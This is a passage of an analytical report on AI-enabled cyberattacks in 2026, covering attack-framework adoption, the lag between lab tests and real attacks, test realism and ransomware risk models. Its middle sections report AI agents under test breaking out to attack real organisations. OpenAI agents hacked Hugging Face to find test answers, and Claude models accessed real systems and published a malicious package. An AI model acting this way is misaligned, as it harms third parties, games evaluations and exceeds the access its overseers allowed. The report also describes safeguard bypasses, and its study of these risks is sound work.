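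The total of 8,427 consoles covers almost six months, so it is much larger than the number running at any one time. About 4,200 were online in the final week of the data. In its alert, the FBI mentioned more than 1,600 exposed consoles in early November, but that figure came from a different company's scans, and comparing it with the six-month total would greatly exaggerate the growth.

The median console stayed reachable for eight days, and 1,458 of them (17 percent) lasted at least 30 days. The 17 percent is an underestimate, because consoles that appeared in the last month of the data could not have reached 30 days. About 4,700 consoles appeared in that month, at a rate of about 1,100 a week. Among the remaining 3,700, about 39 percent lasted 30 days or more. This suggests that many operators kept using the software after first trying it, though a company testing its own defences might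 do the same.

A console count can't be converted into a number of attacks. The Hacker News cautions that many consoles belong to researchers and authorised testers, and that a console is counted twice if it moves to a new internet address. The count also misses consoles behind a firewall. It is compatible with very different numbers of targets, as two invented examples show. If 5 percent of the 8,427 consoles belong to attackers and each attacks two organisations, there are about 840 targets. If 30 percent do and each attacks 50, there are about 126,000.

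The dates also show that consoles and attacks are only loosely connected. The FBI traces malicious campaigns to August, when hardly any consoles were visible. Miessler's index links only 26 attacker groups to frameworks of any kind. A few busy groups could be causing most of the harm, while thousands of consoles only scan their owners' machines.

### How long the delay is

One can estimate how far attackers lag behind laboratories by comparing when a capability first appeared in a test, an open-weight model, a free framework and a reported attack. The lag depends heavily on the capability.

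| Capability | Test | Open-weight model | Free framework | Reported attack | From test to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a publicly described flaw | April 2024 | By August 2026 | Before June 2026 | September 2025 | 17 months |
| Attacking several machines on a network without human help | April 2026 | Possibly July 2026 | July 2026 | August 2026 | 4 months |
| Finding zero-days in large numbers without human help | April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None by early December 2026 | Nearly 8 months so far |

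The first row starts with the experiment in which GPT-4 exploited most of a set of known vulnerabilities after reading their descriptions. It ends 17 months later with the attacks by GTG-1002, an espionage group that used Claude to exploit a flaw in a web server. But one early case doesn't show wide adoption. If the end point is instead September 2026, when the NCSC's "marked rise" began, the delay is 29 months.

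The delay could also be counted from April 2026, when anybody could buy access to the agents that solved all of RAND's challenges for less than $20. The earlier GPT-4 needed a description of each flaw and could not have done most of the work around the exploit. The rise in Britain came only five months after April. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform hacking within "months" rather than years, which was roughly right for attacks of this kind.

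The four months in the second row probably make attackers look faster than they were. The test in that row is AISI's first company range, The Last Ones, which Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete. The attackers who used ARTEX in August may have had much weaker models and easier targets, so their attacks do not prove that attackers had caught up with Mythos. The FBI found that the ARTEX attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, and in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, an agent with one of these models did not reach the internal network in its only unaided run. The open-weight date is also uncertain because it rests on early research into GLM-5.2.

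A different definition would put attackers ahead of the laboratory tests. GTG-1002 used Claude to steal credentials and move through a victim's systems in September 2025, seven months before any model finished AISI's test, The Last Ones. The group's human operators stepped in at a few important points, which the test did not allow. Attackers don't need to wait for a fully autonomous system if a partly autonomous one is useful.

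The third row has no end date because nobody has reported attackers using AI to find zero-days on anything like the scale of Mythos. In May, Google described one attacker who had used AI to help find a vulnerability. If that single case counts as uptake, the delay was about a month. An average of the known delays would be too short because it would leave out capabilities that attackers have not yet used.

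Attackers seem to have waited longest for convenient software before making wide use of AI against familiar weaknesses. Models had been able to exploit known flaws since 2024, and PentAGI and CAIRN were already online before June 2026. Yet attacks became common only around the time ARTEX appeared, and attackers adopted that framework within weeks. This fits the forum study's account of people who prefer ready-made tools. But cheap models were improving over the same months, and either change might have been enough, so the timing doesn't prove that convenient software was the cause.

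These estimates give very different forecasts for harder targets. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardened Zero Energy range in mid-November 2026. Comparable attacks would arrive in March 2027 if the delay is four months, and in April 2028 if it is 17 months. Astra's safeguards and the lack of a known open-weight equivalent make the earlier date less likely, but the record is too short to rule it out. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised organisations on 1 December to reassess their risk and expose less to the internet.

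### Whether investigators simply started looking

Attackers may have been using AI agents all along, and reports may have risen in the autumn only because investigators learned what to look for. The timing gives this some support, since the FBI, Google, the European Commission, the NCSC and the Swiss authorities all made announcements within 12 days in November. Each announcement gave other organisations a reason to search their logs, and the FBI's alert included technical traces to search for.

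But the growth in consoles is hard to explain this way. The researchers searched for the same icon in scans going back to June, so new interest in ARTEX could not have changed how many consoles they found in August. That interest could have led defenders to set up their own consoles, though, so the count is strong evidence that the software spread but weaker evidence that attacks did.

Better recognition also cannot explain the greater demand for incident response. Officials were already alert to the danger in June, when the Five Eyes issued their warning, yet Martin reported no matching rise in attacks as late as 22 September.

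Better recognition and more attacks probably both contributed to the rise in reports of AI-run attacks, but without a published count, nobody can say how much each contributed. For example, if reports rose fivefold while investigators became twice as likely to recognise an AI-run attack (invented figures), the attacks themselves rose 2.5-fold.

The period before July is the hardest to judge. Investigators could not have found ARTEX in the spring because it had not yet been released, but attackers might have been using older or private frameworks that left less familiar traces. If they then switched to ARTEX, part of the apparent rise would come from their moving to a tool that investigators could recognise. The true increase would then be smaller than the reports suggest, and attackers would have started earlier than the dates in the table.

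## Whether the tests overstate what AI can do against real targets

Attackers would also have less reason to use AI if it worked much better in tests than against real companies. Simulated networks are simpler than real ones, and testers often make choices that help the model. Other choices hold it back, so it isn't obvious whether the results are too high or too low overall. In 2026, several models being tested got into the systems of real organisations, which allows a rough check on the laboratory results.

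### Test conditions that help the model

Anyone who attempts a capture-the-flag task knows that there is a flag to find, whereas the criminal attacking the freight company could spend a week on a login page that has no usable flaw. AISI's first two ranges gave models this advantage because AISI had planted routes through them. ExploitGym also does so by giving the model an input that triggers the flaw. AISI planted nothing in Zero Energy, which largely removed the advantage. The models could still guess that testers would choose a network that could be breached, but they could not use that guess to work out where to look.

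All three AISI ranges also gave the model access to the network from the start. The configuration mistake on Zero Energy added to this advantage. Zorz reports that it let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected services without first taking over the machines at the network's edge. Starting with access may matter less than it seems, because criminals can buy stolen logins or ready-made access from other criminals.

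No people or AI systems responded to attacks on any of these ranges. Zero Energy had endpoint protection, software that watches each machine and blocks suspicious activity, and the Astra models succeeded despite it. But AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it worked badly with the range's simulated machines. The systems also had only the patches available before September 2026. Many real companies have gaps like these, but a careful company would not have them.

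AISI's ranges also don't penalize a model for setting off alerts, so it has no reason to avoid them. This matters more in a long attack. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a security team has a 10 percent chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would escape notice about 1 percent of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, the figure is 20 percent, and at the 5.3 hours of its fastest run, 57 percent. A faster model may therefore be much more dangerous to a defended network, unless doing the same things in less time sets off more alerts per hour.

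Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards, and AISI did so for Zero Energy. The result shows what the Astra models can do, but not what a criminal could do with them through an ordinary account. How much the two differ depends on how well the safeguards work. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a method that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final version. Safeguards matter much less for attackers who use cheap Chinese models, as most ARTEX attackers did.

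Testers also let a model start again after a failed run, whereas a real victim may notice the first attempt and close the security gap. Extra runs don't raise the average success rate, but they make it easier to say that a model "can" complete a range. Three successes in ten runs were enough to say this of Mythos Preview in April. GPT-6.2 Astra's result doesn't depend on extra runs, because it solved Zero Energy in all 12. But within each run, it could retry a failed step as often as its budget allowed.

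Finally, a model's training data may have included the answers. This affects public puzzles and benchmarks built from published flaws, and it may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra did much worse on the newer flaws in ExploitBench. The models in the Zero Energy test could not have memorized a published solution, because the designers had not created one. Their training data presumably included a great deal about the Windows software on the range, but human attackers have read a great deal about it too.

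### How failures add up over a long attack

If an attack needs ten steps and the model succeeds at each 90 percent of the time, it completes the attack only 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). A benchmark that tested the steps separately would report 90 percent. Capture-the-flag scores can therefore greatly overstate a model's chance of completing an attack. Cyber ranges avoid this problem because they test the steps in sequence.

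Retries can greatly raise the success rate. If the model gets two tries at each step, and the second is as likely to work as the first, its chance of failing a step falls from 10 percent to 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). Its chance of completing all ten steps is then about 90 percent (0.99^10).

But a second try often fails for the same reason as the first. Suppose each step has a 5 percent chance of presenting an obstacle the model can never overcome, and the remaining failures are random. The chance of completing a step on the first try is still 90 percent, but allowing a second try raises it only to 94.7 percent. The model then completes the whole attack 58 percent of the time.

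Defenders make retries riskier. Suppose again that all failures are bad luck, but that each try has a 5 percent chance of alerting defenders, who then end the attack. With one try per step, the model has an 85.5 percent chance (0.95 × 0.9) of passing a step unnoticed. Allowing a second try when the first fails unnoticed raises this to 93.6 percent.

| Invented conditions | Ten steps, one try at each | Ten steps, up to two tries at each |
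|---|---|---|
| All failures are bad luck, no defenders | 35% | 90% |
| Half of the failures are permanent, no defenders | 35% | 58% |
| All failures are bad luck, defenders catch 1 try in 20 | 21% | 52% |

In this example, defenders who miss 95 percent of attempts still cut the model's success by about 40 percent. Lasting obstacles matter about as much as detection if the model can retry. An undefended range with a planted route has neither problem, because no one is watching and the designers know every step is possible. Zero Energy could have contained lasting obstacles, so the Astra models' perfect record there is better evidence of persistence than a perfect record on The Last Ones would be.

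### Test conditions that hold the model back

Some test conditions, most clearly the limit on tokens, make a model look weaker than it would be in an attacker's hands. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimated time horizons, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. An attacker can choose a higher limit, and at Zero Energy's median cost of $168 per run, $5,000 would pay for about 30 runs.

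Models under test may also lack tools that attackers have. AISI used to give some of its agents internet access for this reason. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced tighter controls after agents used that access to act against real systems. The change makes testing safer, but an attacker's agent can still download software and look up how a product works.

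Tests of autonomous hacking also leave out human help. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, a person sometimes got a stalled agent working again.

Testers also replace tasks that have become too easy with harder ones. This keeps a test useful for comparing the best models, but it makes the test less like an ordinary target. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, but Zero Energy's designers had tried to remove the weak passwords and forgotten keys that real attackers rely on. A model that fails this test could still break into a freight company with 300 staff where those weaknesses remain.

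These errors do not fully cancel out, because they affect different targets. Leaving out defenders mostly distorts predictions of attacks on banks and government agencies with security teams, and leaving out easy weaknesses mostly distorts those for small companies. Siddik argues that existing benchmarks do not estimate the real-world risk of autonomous hacking at all. Evidence from real networks is therefore especially valuable.

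### Agents and professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested AI agents and ten professionals on a large university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work over four days. The researchers counted only the first ten hours of each agent's work. Every participant had an account with a student's permissions, so the study did not test whether an outsider could get in.

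The researchers built a scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns several agents to different targets at once and another component checks their findings. One version used only GPT-5, and the other combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers also tried six existing agents. They scored each valid finding for its severity and technical difficulty, and gave more credit for exploiting a flaw than for just confirming it.

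| Place out of 15 | Participant | Reported findings | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

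The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The scoring rewarded difficult exploits, which attackers have no reason to prefer over easy ones. But ARTEMIS would still have come second if only severity had counted, with 54 points against 64 for the best professional.

The agents made far more false reports than the professionals. Eight of the ten professionals submitted nothing invalid, while almost half of the findings from the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS were wrong. In one case, it reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page. Such mistakes waste an attacker's time, as they did for GTG-1002. The agents also struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control product, but ARTEMIS missed it, apparently because exploiting it meant using a web page designed for people.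 But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that every professional had missed because modern browsers refused to open its page.

#### Finding the weak point

The researchers then tested why ARTEMIS had missed four flaws that people found. They gave the GPT-5 version up to two hours to find each flaw at each of five hint levels. It found the intended flaw in 7 of 12 trials with the three strongest hints, but in only 1 of 8 with the two weakest. This suggests that the agent had more trouble recognising a weak point than exploiting it. It is also direct evidence that tests built around a known flaw can overstate what a model can do. The researchers ran only one trial for each combination of flaw and hint level, so the exact numbers could easily have been different.

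#### Tooling and cost

A simple scaffold can hide a model's ability, and tests that use only puzzles can miss this. On Cybench, the public set of puzzles, GPT-5 scored about the same in ARTEMIS (48.6 percent) as in the simpler CyAgent (45.9 percent). On the university network, it scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent.

The scaffold also affected whether the models refused the task. Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, refused outright, but the same underlying models never refused when run in ARTEMIS.

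Lin and colleagues reported that ARTEMIS could cost as little as $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. A member of the research team also watched every agent throughout, and the hourly costs do not include that person's time.

Ten professionals are too few to show how agents compare with professionals in general, and the winner had studied the network from outside before the official start. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. The study avoided planted flaws and most of the simplifications of a laboratory network, but, as in a laboratory, nobody was trying to stop the attackers. Its models were from 2025 and much weaker than the Astra models, so it is good evidence that agents could find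 serious weaknesses on a large real network well before the strongest range results of 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. It had reduced their refusals and turned off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its public products. The test environment had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents found and exploited a zero-day in software connected to that environment, moved through the company's research systems and reached the internet. They then used stolen logins and more zero-days to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for information that would help them pass the test.

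OpenAI later reported that the agents began to reach the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July. An independent METR investigation found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

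Many of the usual doubts about tests do not apply to this attack. The target, Hugging Face, was a working company with defenders, nobody had planted a way in, and the agents started outside its network. OpenAI concluded that capabilities measured in the laboratory "do apply in real-world settings". OpenAI sells AI models and has an interest in describing them as powerful, but the attack was also an embarrassing failure, and Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in before OpenAI explained its part.

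The incident also shows that a model that fails a hard test can still do harm. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet it helped break into Hugging Face. The prototype may have done the most difficult work, and hundreds of agents had far more opportunities than a model gets in a single run on a range.

Few attackers could repeat this attack in the same way, because they would need an equally strong model without safeguards and enough computing power to run hundreds of agents for days. Hugging Face's security team, using its own AI agents, detected and stopped the attack, but only after the attacking agents had reached production systems. The incident is therefore evidence that defenders can limit such an attack, but not that they can reliably prevent it.

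If agents can get a benchmark's answers by breaking out of the test, a high score may come from finding the answers instead of solving the tasks. The score would then overstate their skill at those tasks, even though the break-out itself required real hacking skill.

### Claude's access to real systems

The Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

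These incidents had a simpler cause than OpenAI's. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Claude mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. It got into them by basic means, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login.

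In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software library, and it ran on 15 real systems before the library removed it about an hour later. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further in. In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

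Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records its first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Finds 4th Claude AI Hacking Incident Missed in Earlier Review* (Waqas, 2026) reports that this discovery led to a review of 481 million test transcripts.

The figure of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, doesn't measure Claude's success rate against real targets, because in most runs Claude probably never tried to attack a real system when it could work on the simulated one. The research model's one break-in among 9,000 scanned targets isn't a success rate either, since scanning a target takes much less effort than attacking it, and the model stopped soon after it got in. The review also looked for successful access, so it provides little information about failed attempts.

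The incidents show that skills from capture-the-flag tasks carry over to attacks on at least some real organisations. In the January case, a model got into a real system three months before any model completed The Last Ones, AISI's weakly defended test range. Some real targets must therefore be easier than that range, which means tests do not always overstate the danger.

Anthropic reached two of the first three organisations before it published its report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Tests without defenders may therefore be realistic for some companies. Two cases are too few to show how common such companies are. Even if each organisation had a 70 percent chance of noticing such an intrusion, both would miss it 9 percent of the time.

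AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents under test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. These agents had open internet access, and AISI had disabled some of their safety filters. The incident adds to the evidence that agents will act outside a test when they can. It is weaker evidence of hacking skill than the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, because an agent can act against an organisation without breaking into it.

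In a planned exercise, AISI spent two weeks using a range of models to search for mistakes in the settings of a staging copy of its own research platform, and found several real problems. The models worked with AISI's engineers and had no need to hide, so the exercise was closer to a security review than an attack. But the problems had arisen in AISI's ordinary work rather than being created by a test designer.

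### Tests with active defenders

The accidents provide little information about how well models cope with a prepared security team. To measure that, researchers need to run the same attack with and without defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses this design, with AI agents on both sides.

The researchers first ran their attacking agent on practice networks without defenders, where it compromised every machine. For the main comparison, they used MHBench, an open-source platform for building simulated networks, and private scenarios from a company that provides exercises for armed forces and governments. They ran each scenario without a defending agent, then with one. On MHBench, they tried increasingly sophisticated defences, including a defender at a single chokepoint and defenders on individual machines.

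This design isolates the defender's effect better than comparing scores from two different ranges, because the network stays the same. If an attacker succeeds in eight of ten runs without a defender and three of ten with one (invented figures), the network cannot explain the difference. The private scenarios also make it unlikely that the attacker had seen a solution in training. But an AI defender is not a full substitute for a security team. It may respond faster than a person, but it may also miss activity that an experienced employee would find odd, such as a payroll clerk's account searching for engineering files.

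A useful test would also penalise defenders for interrupting legitimate activity. A defender could stop nearly every attack by disconnecting any machine that behaved unusually, but a real company could not work like that. If an agent defends a network with no users, testers need to simulate ordinary activity and measure how much of it the agent interrupts. Otherwise, the test may overstate how well the defence works, just as a test on an undefended range overstates how well the attack works.

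If models' ability to evade detection keeps improving as slowly as it did in Irregular's tests, results on undefended ranges will increasingly overstate what models can do against companies that watch their networks closely, and defended tests will matter more. Greater speed could partly make up for poor evasion, though.

### How much of the gap overstatement can explain

By December 2026, tests that overstated AI's ability could no longer explain why AI-run attacks on weakly defended organisations had been so rare. Models had already got into such organisations during tests, using simple methods. The attacks that Britain's NCSC began to see in September also used familiar weaknesses, often with cheaper models than those that performed best in the laboratory. AI had been good enough to attack easy targets for at least several months before such attacks increased.

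Overstatement by the tests is a better explanation for the lack of known AI-run attacks on well-defended companies. No published test from 2026 shows a model getting into a hardened network from the internet, avoiding an alert security team and then completing a criminal's objective. Zero Energy tested only movement through the network, and GPT-6 Astra failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. At Hugging Face, agents did get in from outside, but the attack required zero-days and hundreds of agents, and the defenders eventually stopped it.

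The strongest results are also very recent. Before April 2026, no model had completed even AISI's weakly defended company range, so the scarcity of AI-run attacks in 2024 and 2025 hardly conflicted with the range results. Test results and incident data came into their sharpest conflict only when the Astra models solved Zero Energy, a result AISI published on 1 December. There has been little time since then to see whether that result applies to attacks on real companies.

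Even if the tests greatly overstate what AI can do, attacks might still be cheap enough to worry about. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in only 5 percent of attacks on real companies, one-twentieth of its success rate on Zero Energy, and each attempt still cost $168. Each successful attack would then cost about $3,400 in computing. An attacker would also have to get around the model's safeguards, get into each network and risk alerting the victims with failed attempts. These obstacles could easily cost more than the computing, but a test that starts inside the network with safeguards off cannot measure them.

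## Why more hacking skill need not mean more damage

After breaking into a company, a criminal still has to persuade it to pay, launder the ransom, and avoid arrest. If one of these tasks already limits the criminal's income, an AI system that breaks into companies faster may add little to the damage. AI-run attacks could then stay rare even if the tests are accurate and investigators miss nothing.

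### What holds a ransomware gang back

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research group SaferAI, includes figures on the ransomware business. Many gangs rent their ransomware from an operator, who takes about 20 percent of each ransom and often negotiates with the victim and launders the money. Only about 30 percent of victims pay. A successful attack on a firm with 75 to 250 employees takes roughly ten days of one person's work, much of it spent choosing the victim, moving through the network, finding the backups and negotiating.

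Suppose a gang can break into 13 companies a year and has enough negotiators for 20 (invented figures). If AI doubles the break-ins to 26, the gang can still negotiate with only 20 victims, so its income rises by about half. Doubling the break-ins again would add no income until the gang found more negotiators.

Some of these limits look weak. Services that disguise the origin of cryptocurrency charge only 1 to 3 percent, and criminals have tens of millions of small and medium-sized firms to attack. Fear of arrest may steer gangs towards smaller victims, which draw less police attention. But after police broke up the LockBit gang, the number of ransomware groups listing victims rose from 43 to 68, so arrests may scatter criminals without reducing their number.

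Other attackers are limited by their motives, which better hacking tools do not change. A spy agency wants particular secrets, and breaking into a thousand freight companies would not help it get them. A government that could damage another country's power grid may hold back for fear of retaliation.

AI can also help with work other than hacking. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations within a month in 2025. The agent broke into networks, stole data and wrote customised ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. If AI can also handle the negotiation that follows, a shortage of negotiators will not limit gangs for long.

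### Saxe's argument

Joshua Saxe argues in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that attackers choose the easiest way to get the outcome they want. Most can already get it through phishing, leaked passwords and publicly known flaws, so new flaws would not help them much. Saxe was responding to the many people who reacted to Claude Mythos by predicting that rapid growth in AI's ability to find vulnerabilities would make attacks grow just as fast.

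Saxe points to three earlier predictions that followed the same logic. Convincing chatbots were supposed to lead to vastly more social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), AI voices to vastly more phone scams, and deepfakes to vastly more misinformation. All three increased to some extent, but Saxe argues that the increases were much smaller than predicted, even though the tools became almost free and needed no special skill. Saxe considers a sudden, large increase in attacks using new exploits even less likely, because using a new exploit against a real target takes more skill and infrastructure than expanding a phishing business.

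A reader of the essay objected that losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre had risen from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. The increase is large, but its timing is weak evidence of a wave of AI-enabled crime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the FBI's figure for 2024 as $16.6 billion. Reported losses grew by an average of 41 percent a year from 2020 to 2024, then by 26 percent in 2025, when AI was more capable and more widely available. The totals also cover internet crime of every kind, and they can rise because more victims report their losses.

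Events in 2026 mostly support Saxe's claim about vulnerabilities. By early November, experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the record number of patches, and that autumn's AI-run attacks relied on familiar weaknesses. The jump in exploited zero-days in August may be an exception, but nobody has shown how many of those flaws AI found.

Saxe also expected attackers to take up AI gradually, but they adopted ARTEX within weeks of its release. Saxe's principle can explain this too, because ARTEX made familiar methods easier. But the principle fits both slow and fast uptake, so using it to predict which tools will spread requires knowing what each kind of attacker finds difficult. Saxe recommends researching this, including which attackers a new model would help and how much more they would achieve.

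### Capability, adoption and impact

Lukošiūtė and Swanda had made this argument more systematically in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (January 2025). A risk assessment normally identifies a danger, then estimates how often it will occur and how much harm it will do. A hacking benchmark identifies a danger but provides only part of the information needed to estimate how often it will occur, because attackers may not use a capability even if the model has it.

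Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt AI if it cuts costs, lets them reach many more targets, needs little expertise or helps them evade defences. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in people who could not attack before.

AI-written phishing seems to meet most of the conditions for adoption. Yet the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's count of phishing attacks rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly. The group attributed the drop to the closure of a programme that gave away web addresses. Free addresses may therefore have mattered more to phishing gangs than AI help with writing.

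Some scammers may not want better writing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately send suspicious-looking messages so that only the most gullible people reply. A fluent email could then waste a scammer's time by attracting replies from people who will never pay. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption of AI could also explain the phishing figures.

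Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested their approach on the case of attackers who ask a chatbot for technical help. Three leading models answered at least 90 percent of 100 realistic requests, and between 33 and 55 percent of their answers were correct. Despite these scores, Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the danger to be only moderate, because the chatbots sped up known techniques without enabling new kinds of attack or letting complete beginners carry out a whole attack.

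They also said that some developments would concern them more, such as a much more accurate open-weight model without safety training, or free software that automated the work after a break-in. By the autumn of 2026, attackers had something close to both in ARTEX and the cheap Chinese models it ran on. They had therefore identified important warning signs in advance. But "moderate" is a judgement without a number, so it is hard to tell how much the risk has grown since.

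### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tries to work out which parts of an attack AI would make much easier. It starts with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks, which Google's threat analysts had collected from over 20 countries. These include people asking about a publicly known vulnerability or trying to write a more persuasive email, so the figure is not a count of break-ins.

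The researchers used these records, other incident data and expert advice to choose seven types of attack. For each type, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers struggle to make progress. They considered the time, effort and knowledge each stage requires, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. Then they asked how AI might reduce these difficulties.

| Type of attack | One bottleneck | How AI might reduce the cost |
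|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Researching the target | Quickly gathering and analysing public information |
| Malware | Avoiding detection | Producing variants that security software does not recognise |
| Denial of service (flooding a service with traffic) | Getting past filters and traffic limits | Changing the attack as defenders respond |
| Man in the middle (intercepting communications) | Analysing traffic as it passes | Picking out sensitive data in real time |
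| SQL injection (entering database commands into a website) | Finding a vulnerable input field | Searching websites automatically |
| Zero-day attack | Discovering the flaw | Searching large amounts of code |

Murray and colleagues list the seventh type, cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in visitors' browsers.

Rodriguez and colleagues expected AI to matter most where attackers had needed scarce experts, such as in finding a zero-day, which can take months of specialised work. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, a summary for Google DeepMind, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) also thought that existing tests often overlooked evasion and persistence (keeping access to a system for a long time), and that AI could be particularly effective at both.

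Simple arithmetic shows why the choice of stage matters. If a stage makes up a share f of an attack's total cost, and AI makes that stage k times cheaper, the new cost as a fraction of the old one is:

new cost / old cost = 1 − f + f / k

If one stage of an attack makes up 40 percent of the total cost and AI cuts the cost of that stage to a tenth, the attack still costs 64 percent as much as before. If the stage makes up only 5 percent, making it free saves only 5 percent. This calculation does not apply to attackers who could not complete the stage without AI, because AI then makes possible an attack they could not have carried out before.

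The savings in this analysis are experts' judgements about what AI might do, not measurements from real attacks. The analysis also stops when the attacker achieves a goal inside the victim's systems, so it leaves out ransom negotiation and money laundering.

### From a benchmark score to yearly harm

A quantitative risk model combines capability, adoption and impact in one calculation. Murray and colleagues use this formula:

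expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The study models nine scenarios, ranging from simple phishing to state espionage. For each, it first estimates the harm without AI, then how each factor in that estimate would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular benchmark tasks.

One scenario covers skilled ransomware gangs that break into firms with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in an internet-facing application. Murray and colleagues started with an estimated 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person gangs, that 80 of those gangs attacked firms of this size, and that 32 of the 80 both stole and encrypted data. Because about 29 percent of ransomware attacks start with a software flaw, they estimated that roughly 10 of the 32 gangs fit the scenario.

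They estimated the gang's attempts per year at 150 based on its available working time, 350 based on its past successes, and 400 based on the income needed to keep its members motivated. They settled on 200, giving most weight to working time.

An attack succeeds only if the gang completes every necessary step.

| Step | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
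| Gaining greater privileges | 70% |
| Exploring the network | 85% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Controlling the compromised machines | 90% |
| Sending the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting systems | 80% |

Multiplying these chances gives 6.4 percent. The expected ransom from a successful attack is $165,000, because 30 percent of victims pay an average of $550,000. Adding $650,000 for recovery brings the harm to about $0.8 million, so the yearly total is:

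10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million

Recovery makes up about 80 percent of that harm. Negotiation and payment limits therefore restrict the gang's income more directly than they restrict the victims' losses. A firm must pay to restore its encrypted servers even if the gang never collects a ransom.

Under the formula, if AI improved hacking skill enough to raise the chance of getting in from 60 to 80 percent and changed nothing else, the harm would rise by a third, to about $136 million. If AI made every step certain to succeed, the same 2,000 attempts would cause about $1.6 billion in harm. Any increase beyond that would have to come from more gangs, more attempts or more costly attacks.

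#### Adding AI to the model

To account for AI, Murray and colleagues used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. For example, an expert might look at a BountyBench task and estimate how many gangs would operate if criminals had an AI system that could solve it. Nine human experts made such estimates for the ransomware scenario. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers used an AI model to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

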